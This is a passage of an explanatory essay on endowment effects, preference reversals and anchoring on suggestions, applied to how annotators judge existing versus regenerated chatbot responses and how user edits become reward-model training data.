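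The mug result is less secure than this exchange suggests. Isoni and colleagues reproduced it, but Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried and failed to do so in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*.

People who trade often also seem less inclined to keep what they are given. The economist John List tested people who deal in sports memorabilia and found no significant tendency to keep the item they were given among those who made six or more trades a month. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, the tendency was weaker among people who made at least eleven sports-card trades a month. Practice may teach people to give things up more easily, or people who don't mind giving things up may be more likely to become dealers.

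Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, found it odd that experience trading sports cards would help people choose between a mug and chocolate. They proposed that people avoid trades partly because trading itself feels risky, and that by avoiding trades they rarely learn otherwise. They tested this in three trading rounds with 74 participants in Martinique, mostly economics students. In some sessions trading was optional. In the others, participants lost their object unless they swapped it for the other type. Afterwards, everyone received either a rewritable DVD or a packet of paper and could privately exchange it for the other. Participants from the optional sessions showed a clear tendency to keep the item they were given, while those who had been forced to trade showed no such tendency.

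Annotators who have already replaced hundreds of existing answers may likewise be less attached to them than a user who sees the choice once a month. Nobody appears to have tested this. Practice may make less difference here than in trading, because swapping one response for another involves no trading partner and little risk.

### Newer tests of loss aversion

Some economists have tried to defend the theory by changing the reference point. In a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people measure gains and losses relative to what they expect to have, rather than what they currently have. Students who receive a mug usually expect to keep it, so the model can explain Knetsch's result. It also implies that people would be more willing to swap the mug if they knew they might have to give it up anyway.

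Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014), in *Randomizing Endowments*, tested that prediction by telling people the probability that they would have to exchange their object. The results consistently contradicted the model. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, gave nobody an object at the start. They treated a mug and a pen alike except in how likely people were to end up owning each one, and found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect.

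In the newest large test, 4,000 American adults priced lotteries for real money across four representative surveys. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found the usual gap between selling and buying prices, but little evidence that it was larger among people who were more averse to losses in gambles. People's selling prices were also at best weakly correlated with their buying prices. If everyone roughly doubled the same underlying value when selling, people with high buying prices should also have had high selling prices. Plott and Zeiler would presumably object to the use of lotteries here too, but this result also counts against loss aversion.

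Reviews of this research disagree about whether loss aversion is the leading explanation. Zeiler (2018) covers more than 150 published studies in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?* and concludes that no theory deserves that status. Zeiler, who is a party to the dispute, notes that a 2014 review by Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster still called loss aversion the leading paradigm. Evidence since then has not strengthened the case for the simple version of loss aversion, in which ownership doubles an object's value. It is still quite possible that loss aversion contributes in some settings, particularly where people hold an object they mean to use.

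### Preferring to do nothing

In most of these experiments, people can keep the object by doing nothing but have to act to swap it, so a preference for inaction would look just like a preference for the current state.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated a preference for the status quo from a preference for inaction by using scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. People still preferred inaction, even though this led to change. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that resulted from an action, whether the action changed things or kept them the same. In a separate task that required no action, Ritov and Baron found no status quo bias. They concluded that a bias towards inaction explains at least part of what researchers had called status quo bias.

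In AI feedback, then, the effect of a screen depends on what happens if the person does nothing. If the existing answer stays until someone clicks "Replace", inaction favours that answer. If a regenerated answer replaces it automatically and the user has to go back to recover the old one, inaction favours the new answer, even though the old one was there first. When annotators must click one of two buttons to continue, neither response benefits from inaction.

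### What each cause predicts for an annotator

The two explanations of floating ice from the first section can show how the causes differ. Suppose an annotator values the short one's simplicity at 3 points and the long one's better chemistry at 4. Without labels, the annotator picks the long one. Now suppose the developer labels the short one as the existing answer.

**Loss aversion** can act here only if the label alone makes the annotator treat the short answer as the reference point. If it does, and losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the 3 points of simplicity lost by switching count as 6, which outweighs the 4 points of chemistry gained, so the annotator keeps the short answer. The effect should disappear when the challenger is worse in no respect, for example when it is the same text with one clumsy sentence fixed, because the annotator then loses nothing by switching. Researchers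 can test this directly with such pairs, provided the improvement is small enough that some annotators still pick the incumbent.

**Inference from the label** works by changing what the annotator believes. Suppose that, from reading alone, an annotator thinks there is a 60% chance that the long answer is more accurate than the short one. The short answer is labelled as the existing one, and in this annotator's experience the existing answer has been more accurate in 70% of cases, perhaps because editors had already checked it. If the two clues are independent, the odds for the long answer are (60/40) × (30/70), or about 0.64 to 1, which is a probability of 39%, so the annotator picks the short one. The effect should be largest for claims that annotators can't check themselves, and smallest for differences they can judge directly, such as tone. The label can also count against the existing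 answer if users usually regenerate answers because something was wrong with them.

**Politeness** can affect raters' choices only when there is someone they might offend. The label "current answer" doesn't mention anyone, so it should have little effect of this kind. The label "the answer your team leader approved" might have a large effect, especially if the team leader sees the results.

**Inaction** favours whichever response stands if the annotator does nothing, regardless of the label. **Switching cost** favours the response that takes less effort to choose. Suppose replacing the short answer takes an extra step, and the annotator considers avoiding that step worth half a point. The annotator still replaces the short answer, because the long one is a full point better overall. The extra step can change the choice only when the responses are less than half a point apart, so one extra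 click should affect little besides near-ties.

An experiment can tell these causes apart by changing one feature of the screen at a time. On the baseline screen, the existing answer stays unless the annotator clicks "Replace", and the person who wrote that answer can see who replaced it. Each entry in the table gives the predicted change in the existing answer's advantage if that row's cause were the only one.

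| Cause | Annotators learn that a coin toss chose the label | Choices become anonymous | The challenger takes over unless the annotator clicks "Keep" | Both choices need a click, but replacing needs two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Inference from the label | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Politeness | Stays | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Inaction | Stays | Stays | Reverses | Disappears |
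| Switching cost | Stays | Stays | Reverses | Stays |

These predictions follow from the logic of each account and are untested. The row for loss aversion assumes that the label sets the reference point. If annotators instead measured losses from the answer they expected to end up with, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model implies, the third change could also reverse the effect of loss aversion. Several causes probably act together, and if so, a change would shrink the advantage without removing it. An advantage that survived every change would not prove loss aversion, since people may assume that whatever exists is good. The pairs in which the challenger loses nothing would help to distinguish that assumption from loss aversion.

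Annotators must know and believe that a coin toss decided which response was labelled "existing". If the experimenter randomises the labels without telling them, they will reasonably keep treating "existing" as a clue to quality, and the experiment will measure that inference along with any other effects of the label.

### When favouring the existing answer is reasonable

An annotator who trusts an existing answer because editors have checked it is using evidence sensibly, and may even choose more accurately than by reading alone. This is still a problem for the developer, because the preference label was supposed to record a judgment of the two texts, and it now also includes the annotator's guess about their history. If the developer had chosen at random which answer to call "existing", the same reasoning would add only error.

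Annotators can also reasonably keep the existing response to spare a colleague's feelings, or to avoid an extra step when two responses are so close that choosing the better one isn't worth the effort. In either case, the developer doesn't learn which text is better. A preference for inaction is harder to defend in annotation, because leaving a worse answer in place has the same consequences as choosing it.

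Economists disagree most about loss aversion, which Kahneman and colleagues regarded as a basic feature of people's preferences. A person who would miss a mug has a good reason to keep it. An annotator who will never use either explanation of floating ice has no such reason to prefer the existing one. If the short explanation seems better only because it is presented as the existing response, the annotator's preference label doesn't reflect what a child would gain or lose from reading the two explanations.

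## How choosing, rating and rejecting can give different rankings

A screen that presents one response as the existing answer often changes the question too. Instead of picking the better of two responses, the person may have to score the existing one, approve it or say whether to reject it. Psychologists call the form of the answer the response mode, and since about 1970 they have found that changing it can change which of two options ranks higher, an effect called preference reversal. Changing the question could therefore make people seem attached to an existing response even if they aren't.

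### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known reversals come from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets such as this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets pay almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

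In one experiment with hypothetical bets, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. They chose the safe bet about half the time but put a higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

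Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Carelessness is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should produce mismatches in both directions, and even the version of that explanation that fits the data best would make the two kinds equally common.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the prize, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Someone pricing the long shot starts from $16 and lowers the figure to allow for the poor odds, but not by enough. Someone pricing the safe bet starts from $4, which is already close to what the bet is worth. In a second experiment, with 49 other pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected only students' choices, and the size of the prize affected only their prices.

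The students in that second experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, rather than the least they would accept for it. Reversals fell from 83% to 51% of the cases in which students had chosen the safe bet. Sellers had priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payout, whereas buyers priced them about 4 cents below it. The two experiments also used different bets, so the switch from selling to buying may not account for the whole change.

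The reversals persisted when people played for real money. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel after hearing their earlier answers and getting a chance to revise them, and most still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to persuade eleven of them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how someone could take their points by trading the bets with them in a cycle, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

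The starting-point explanation doesn't carry over directly to chatbot responses, because they have no cash prize. But an annotator scoring a response might still start from something easy to quantify, such as the number of errors, and then adjust too little for everything else.

### Trying to make the reversals go away

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed possible faults in the earlier work, including weak incentives, confusion, bargaining habits and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, whom students might suspect of deceiving them. The reversals persisted when Grether and Plott paid some participants according to their decisions, and when they asked others for a sum of money worth exactly as much as the bet, without mentioning a sale.

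Collins and James (2015) describe reversals as robust to these variations, though they note that James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. Collins and James attribute reversals to the response mode combined with randomness in people's choices.

It was still unclear whether people's preferences were incoherent or whether prices and choices measured the same preferences differently. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by also offering a fixed sum of cash as an alternative to each bet. Suppose a student picks the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The student then chooses between the safe bet and $5, and between the long shot and $5.

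If the student would rather have $5 than the long shot, the $6 price was too high. But if the student prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, the choices form a circle, because the student also chose the safe bet over the long shot. Economists call such preferences intransitive. Only about 10% of the reversals were intransitive. In nearly two-thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, and their choices were consistent with one another.

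Annotators' choices could fit the Bradley–Terry formula well and still rank responses differently than their ratings would. Developers of reward models may nonetheless take a good fit as a sign of good data, because Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Reading an answer alone or beside another

People choosing between bets see both at once, while people pricing them usually see one at a time. One participant in the 1971 experiments said a bet's worth changed when "it wasn't being compared with something". Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish joint evaluation, in which people compare several options, from separate evaluation, in which they judge each option by itself.

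Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who heard about only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. This $4 difference was not statistically reliable by itself. Students who heard about both offered more for the torn one, and the change between hearing about one and hearing about both was statistically reliable.

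Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People judging one dictionary rely on what they can assess without a comparison, while seeing both lets them judge the number of entries. The same thing happened when students set salaries for two programmers. One had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in the required language, while the other had average grades and had written 70. Students offered more to the programmer with better grades when they judged the two separately, but more to the experienced one when they compared them.

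Rating options separately can favor the worse one. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces, but only when they saw the sets separately. A chatbot response with several extra correct facts and one obvious typo might similarly be rated lower than a response with neither.

Whether people see one option or two may explain part of the original gambling result. In the experiments reported in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, the classic reversal disappeared. People who saw gambles separately preferred the riskier ones whether they chose or named a price, and people who saw them in pairs preferred the less risky ones in both cases.

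A user who regenerates a chatbot's answer moves from separate to joint evaluation. Suppose the short explanation of floating ice leaves out that water expands when it freezes. A parent reading it alone may not notice. When the longer explanation includes this point, the parent sees the omission, and the existing answer looks worse than it did before. But if the existing answer is unusually thorough and badly formatted, the parent notices the formatting at once and may appreciate the thoroughness only after seeing a less thorough alternative. Reading the existing answer alone first could therefore help or hurt it, depending on which of its qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. This is an inference from Hsee's experiments, because each participant evaluated options either separately or jointly and did not move from one to the other.

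Developers also have to decide which kind of judgment they want. Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments do not settle whether either kind of evaluation is reliable. Chatbot users mostly read one answer at a time, so separate evaluation is better suited to predicting their satisfaction. Comparison is more useful when a medical answer omits a warning, because the omission matters whether or not the reader notices it.

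### Choosing the better option and rejecting the worse one

With two options, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people do not always treat the two tasks as equivalent. He paired a plain option with a mixed one that had more good features and more bad ones. In a custody case, 64% of participants asked which parent to award custody chose the mixed parent, but 55% of those asked which parent to deny custody chose the same parent. The percentages would total about 100 if the tasks were equivalent, but they total 119. Shafir proposed that people look for good features when they choose and for bad features when they reject, and the mixed option has more of both.

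Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 American adults. Two problems gave results similar to Shafir's, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. The average standardised effect was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in Shafir's study. The table shows the shares for the mixed option in four of the problems.

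| Mixed option | Chosen, 1993 | Rejected, 1993 | Chosen, 2021 | Rejected, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent seeking custody | 64% | 55% | 54% | 48% |
| Holiday spot | 67% | 48% | 44% | 51% |
| Lottery | 77% | 40% | 85% | 33% |
| Election candidate | 21% | 92% | 9% | 71% |

An earlier replication project, Many Labs 2, had also failed to reproduce the custody result. Shafir objected that it covered only one of the eight problems, did not vary the order of the options, and used descriptions whose meaning might have changed since the 1990s. Chandrashekar and colleagues tested all eight problems and varied the order of the options, but they kept the old descriptions and had each participant answer every problem instead of two or three.

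Their results fit a rival account that Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997, in which people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection. On this account, differences between the options matter more when people choose, so the favourite wins by a larger margin. In the lottery problem, 85% picked the mixed lottery when choosing, but only 67% kept it when rejecting. In the election problem, where the plain candidate was the favourite, the shares were 91% and 71%. Shafir's account may still hold for other materials, but it is no longer safe to assume that a rejection question hurts options with conspicuous faults.

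### "Which is better?" and "Should this be replaced?"

A replacement question is a kind of rejection question in which annotators can reject only the existing answer. If Wedell is right, this format may make a good response's lead look smaller. Suppose 70 in 100 annotators pick the short explanation of floating ice when asked "Which is better?", but only 60 in 100 end up with it under a replacement question, whichever response is the incumbent. The incumbency effect is then 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. But a developer who compared only the 70% with the 60% for the short explanation as incumbent might conclude that annotators were biased against existing answers.

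People who see no difference between the responses cause a bigger problem. In the invented figures from the first section, 45 in 100 people think the short explanation is better, 35 prefer the long one and 20 find them equally good. Those 20 will probably answer no whether they are asked "Should the short one be replaced?" or "Should the long one be replaced?" The first question therefore leaves 65 in 100 people with the short one, and the second only 45. The incumbency effect is 65 − 45 = 20 points, although nobody likes either response more for already being there. If the 20 had to say which response was better, they might split evenly, and the effect would vanish.

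The "no" answers become misleading only if the developer records each one as a judgment that the existing response is better.

### Ratings and rankings of chatbot responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of rating and ranking in AI feedback. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is now long outdated. Thirteen online workers scored individual responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' answers for each item, turned the scores into rankings (a 5 beats a 4) and compared the two sets of results.

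| Result for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a winner, the other a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats therefore gave different results for 59.4% of pairs, but most of these differences involved a tie, and outright reversals were much rarer. Ordinary disagreement between people may explain a good part of the rest. Within the pair format, Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth worker agreed with the other three 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring rule, the two formats in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Combined answers should be steadier than one worker's, so the format probably still mattered, but less than the 59.4% figure suggests.

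GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave inconsistent results on 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Differences between people cannot explain this, since the same model used both formats. Ties were again the main reason, and the formats gave opposite winners in only 8.9% of pairs.

In another test, annotators still used the 1-to-7 scale but scored both responses side by side. The rankings implied by these paired scores differed from those implied by individual scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. This comes close to Hsee's design, because the scale stays the same and only the chance to compare changes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators pay attention to different qualities in each situation. Estimating how much of the 58% is due to the display would also require knowing how often two rounds of individual scores disagree with each other.

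The workers' explanations give some idea of how their reasons differed between ranking and rating. For one pair, workers who ranked the responses preferred a dense one because the alternative seemed dull, while those who rated each response separately marked the dense one down for being dense and not following the instructions. This is a single example, and for another pair, raters liked the denser response more.

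The format used to evaluate responses also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to select the best of 64 responses to a request. When people compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the ranking-based reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-based one by 5.3. When people scored responses individually, the gains were 4.3 points for the ranking-based model and 5 for the rating-based one.

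### The same annotators in both formats

In that experiment, different people did the rating and the ranking. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 computer-science students do both, using 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. In the SINGLE format, students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the PREFERENCE format, they chose one of two responses or neither, and said how large the difference was. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reordered.

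A student's scores for two responses exactly matched that student's direct choice between them in 60% of cases. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either response, the scores and choices were compatible in 88% of cases and clearly contradicted each other in 12%. Two different students agreed exactly in 54% of cases in the SINGLE format and 59% in the PREFERENCE format. So one student using both formats was about as consistent as two students using the same format.

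Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure related but different things. They also found that the pairs of responses students strongly disagreed on in one format were mostly different from those they strongly disagreed on in the other. This suggests that how hard a pair is to judge depends on the question. Separating the effect of the format from people's ordinary changes of mind would require a third round in which the same students repeat one format.

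Developers often prefer pairwise choices because they expect them to be more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence of this, but Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found some for images in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, both by scoring them individually and by comparing them in pairs. The experts agreed more when comparing pairs, with agreement of 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgments from each format.

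The two results are compatible. The experts had shared training in what to look for, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately did not define "quality" for their students. The experts' many comparisons were also combined into a full ranking of the paintings, but the students' judgments were not combined. Even when annotators agree, their judgments may not be accurate. If they all see the same response labelled as the existing answer, the label could push them all in one direction and make them agree more.

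### Paying to move from one response to another

Researchers have also applied pricing to AI feedback. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that choices alone do not reveal how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would hypothetically pay to go from one response to another.

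This question gives the person a starting response and offers a replacement, much as a regenerate button does. In training, Whitfill and Slocum fit the payment to a difference between scores, r(new) − r(old), so if moving from the short explanation of floating ice to the long one is worth $2, moving back must be worth −$2. This symmetry may not hold, because mug owners in the endowment experiments wanted about twice as much to give up a mug as others thought it was worth. If responses worked the same way, someone who started with the long explanation might want $4 to go back to the short one. Whitfill and Slocum did not test whether swapping the starting response changes the size of the payment.

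The reversal experiments on bets, dictionaries, paintings and chatbot responses show that the way people are asked to judge options can change how they rank them. The experiments can't show that people prefer an existing option, because none of them swapped which option counted as the existing one while keeping the question the same. If a company asks "Which is better?" about new pairs of responses and "Should this be replaced?" about existing responses, a difference between the two sets of labels could come from the question, the response's status as the existing one, or both.

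## What happens when people accept, correct or edit an existing answer

When a screen shows only one answer, the person leaves it unchanged, marks it as wrong or rewrites it. The developer infers a preference from that action instead of asking the person which of two texts is better. The most useful experiments on such screens come from data labelling, where a model often suggests a label, called a pre-annotation, and a person checks it. Accepting a wrong suggestion is called undercorrection, and rejecting a correct one is called overcorrection.

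### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make in this task, and they knew the correct values from expert labels.

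Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right value. For them, disagreeing took more work than agreeing, as it does for a chatbot user who has to rewrite an answer. The first three tables were for a separate test, so the results come from the other seven, which had four wrong suggestions and three right ones.

Participants who had to supply a value marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions but overcorrected less, meaning they rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, overcorrection must have fallen by about 5 points or more to outweigh the extra missed errors and raise accuracy by 2 points. But the accuracy difference disappeared in regressions that controlled for participants' age,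 sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. The drops in corrections and overcorrections remained.

The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are right. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the extra step raises undercorrection by 5 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 10. If nine in ten suggestions are wrong, accuracy falls by 3.5 points. If nine in ten are right, accuracy rises by 8.5 points, even though more of the model's mistakes go uncorrected. A developer with a good model could therefore make it tedious to disagree and see only that accuracy improved.

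Participants missed some kinds of mistake far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One correct suggestion took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

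A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong did not matter either. This is a little surprising if people learn from experience to accept suggestions, though three tables may be too few for that. People's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier left more errors uncorrected, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct suggestions.

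Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so the comparison between the two halves measures the effect of making disagreement take more effort. It can't measure how far the suggestion itself moved people's answers because no group read the tables without one, which Beck and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

### Labels with and without a suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared people who labelled text with and without AI suggestions. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to assign themes, such as "vaccine hesitancy", to quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people in each group labelled each of 200 quotes. One group saw only the quotes. The others also saw labels from GPT-4, a long-outdated OpenAI model. Depending on the group, these labels appeared as text under the quote, as text that named AI as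 the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

The suggestions moved people's labels strongly towards the model's and significantly changed how often the crowd used each theme. Saving clicks can't explain all of this, because people in the two groups that saw the suggestions as text still had to select every label themselves. These groups also took longer, about 78 seconds per quote compared with 54 in the group without suggestions, though part of that time went on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers. Inattention is not an obvious explanation either, because the share of people who failed simple comprehension checks did not change significantly.

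Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels as an answer key for testing language models. The models scored significantly higher when the people who made the key had seen suggestions, so such a score partly measures the model's influence on the key.

Existing answers seem to influence even experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled documents with and without a model's suggestions. Their average agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them.

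These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, since a quote can reasonably fit several themes and a suggestion may remind someone of one they had overlooked. Agreement between annotators doesn't show whether they are, because seeing the same suggestion can make people agree.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) studied what kind of agreement a model's suggestions produce. They asked 18 annotators to mark events in surveillance-style clips and label them as normal or abnormal. Each annotated five clips with suggestions and five without. With suggestions, the average time fell from 190 to 146 seconds and annotators agreed more, but the variety of labels they gave to events changed only slightly. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly helped people agree on when events began and ended, but they call the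 study a pilot and do not rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

So a suggestion can change what people record, even when accepting it saves no clicks. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the suggestion being there first. All the suggestions came from models, and at least some participants knew that, so trust in AI may explain part of the effect.

### A wrong format that survives editing

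A draft can be wrong in one respect and acceptable in others, unlike a suggested label, which is right or wrong as a whole. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. The user wants a style suited to young children. The writing assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes questions and answers, so it writes four questions with a short answer under each.

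The user then edits the draft, calling the sausage in a bun a "yummy snack" and making the sentences simpler and livelier. They keep all four questions, with small changes in wording. When the same user summarises the article without seeing a draft, they write two short paragraphs with no questions.

The draft also seems to have influenced the content. The edited version keeps the draft's references to sauerkraut, jalapeños and New York, while the version written from scratch has none of these and mentions Chicago instead.

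The "user" here is GPT-4o, a language model instructed to prefer a child-friendly style. The example shows how a draft can affect the edited text, but a single case can't show how often this happens with people. A parent editing the same text might delete the questions, or might keep them because children like questions. Because of this problem, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues dropped editing from the benchmark they built, in which the assistant and the simulated user write separate versions.

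If the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the edited summary, the chatbot also learns the question-and-answer format that the user never wanted. If the developer instead records that the edited version is better than the draft, the chatbot learns only that simple, lively wording is better, because both texts use the same format. The draft's mistake then does less damage, but it also goes uncorrected.

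### How edits become training data

Meta's 2024 ranking for Llama 3 puts the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. This gives three pairs, but the annotator directly compared only the chosen and rejected responses. The edited response ranks above the chosen one because the annotator was trying to improve it, and its place above the rejected one is inferred.

Wang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human editors using only the edits in the HelpSteer3 dataset. About 30% of the time, it returned the original response unchanged, even when the accompanying comments named clear problems. The human editors had not done this. Wang and colleagues suspect the model learned to copy because editors keep most of the original words, so copying everything easily gets most words right.

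To stop the editing model from returning plain copies, they trained a reward model on their pairs of good and unsatisfactory edits. Half of the unsatisfactory edits were unchanged copies. After further training with this reward model, the editing model no longer returned plain copies. Treating copies as unsatisfactory was reasonable in this dataset because it left out perfect responses. However, a reward model trained this way could also penalize leaving a response unchanged when it needs no changes.

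The other half were edits in which people ignored the comments and followed their own ideas. These edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, whereas the good edits made them 33 characters longer. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortening to effort, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

Users of writing and coding assistants produce edits without anyone hiring them. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from these edits:

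- **Imitation:** train the model to write what the user ended up with.
- **Preference:** record that the edited version is better than the draft.
- **Cost:** count how much the user changed, and train the model to write drafts that need fewer changes.

### The balance equation

The second method needs an assumption about how editing relates to what people want. Call the request x, one response y and another response y′. Let q(y′|x,y) be the probability that a user who receives y edits it into y′. Let π*(y|x) be the probability that an ideally trained model would answer with y. In the paper, the ideal model keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the original model. Misra and colleagues assume that

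q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

They call this the balance equation. If the ideal model is three times as likely to write the short explanation of floating ice as the long one, then users are three times as likely to turn the long one into the short one as to do the reverse. The equation fixes only the ratio between edits in the two directions, not how often users edit.

From this, Misra and colleagues recover the Bradley–Terry model. A pair of texts can enter the data in two ways. Either the original model writes y and the user turns it into y′, or the model writes y′ and the user turns it into y. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes y, the share of such pairs in which y′ is the edited version, and so the winner, is

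π₀(y|x) q(y′|x,y) / [π₀(y|x) q(y′|x,y) + π₀(y′|x) q(y|x,y′)]

By the balance equation, π*(y′|x) and π*(y|x) can replace the two editing probabilities. The ideal model's probability for a response is proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(−c(y)), where c(y) is the expected amount of editing (with the paper's scaling constant set to 1). The π₀ terms then cancel, and the share becomes σ(c(y) − c(y′)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with −c(y) as the score, so the response that needs less editing gets the higher score.

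### What inertia does to the equation

The equation leaves out people's preference for doing nothing, which Ritov and Baron found in their scenarios. Suppose a user leaves draft y alone with probability s(y), whatever they think of it, and otherwise edits as before. Inertia multiplies the probability of every real edit to y by 1 − s(y), so the ratio becomes

[(1 − s(y)) / (1 − s(y′))] × π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

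Here π* still stands for what users would want without inertia. If users are equally likely to leave any draft unedited, the fraction in square brackets equals 1 and the ratio is unchanged. The developer collects fewer pairs, but they still reflect the right preferences. If some drafts are more tedious to edit than others, the fraction no longer equals 1.

In an example with invented numbers, the model writes the earlier short and long explanations of floating ice 1,000 times each. Without inertia, users change the long one into the short one 300 times and the short one into the long one 100 times. They leave the remaining drafts as they are or change them into something else.

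| Drafts that users leave alone out of inertia | Long edited into short | Short edited into long | Share of these pairs won by the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 50% of both | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 80% of long, 20% of short | 60 | 80 | 43% |

In the last row, the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, which turns a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of the short explanation into 3 to 4 against it. Its Bradley–Terry score goes from 1.10 above the long explanation's to 0.29 below. Users still prefer the short explanation, but they rarely rework the long one, so the long one rarely appears in the data as the losing text.

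Real users almost never turn one exact text into another, so "short" and "long" are better understood as types of response. In a real dataset, the edited version is preferred in every pair. The distortion comes from missing pairs, so a developer who looks only at the pairs in the dataset won't notice it.

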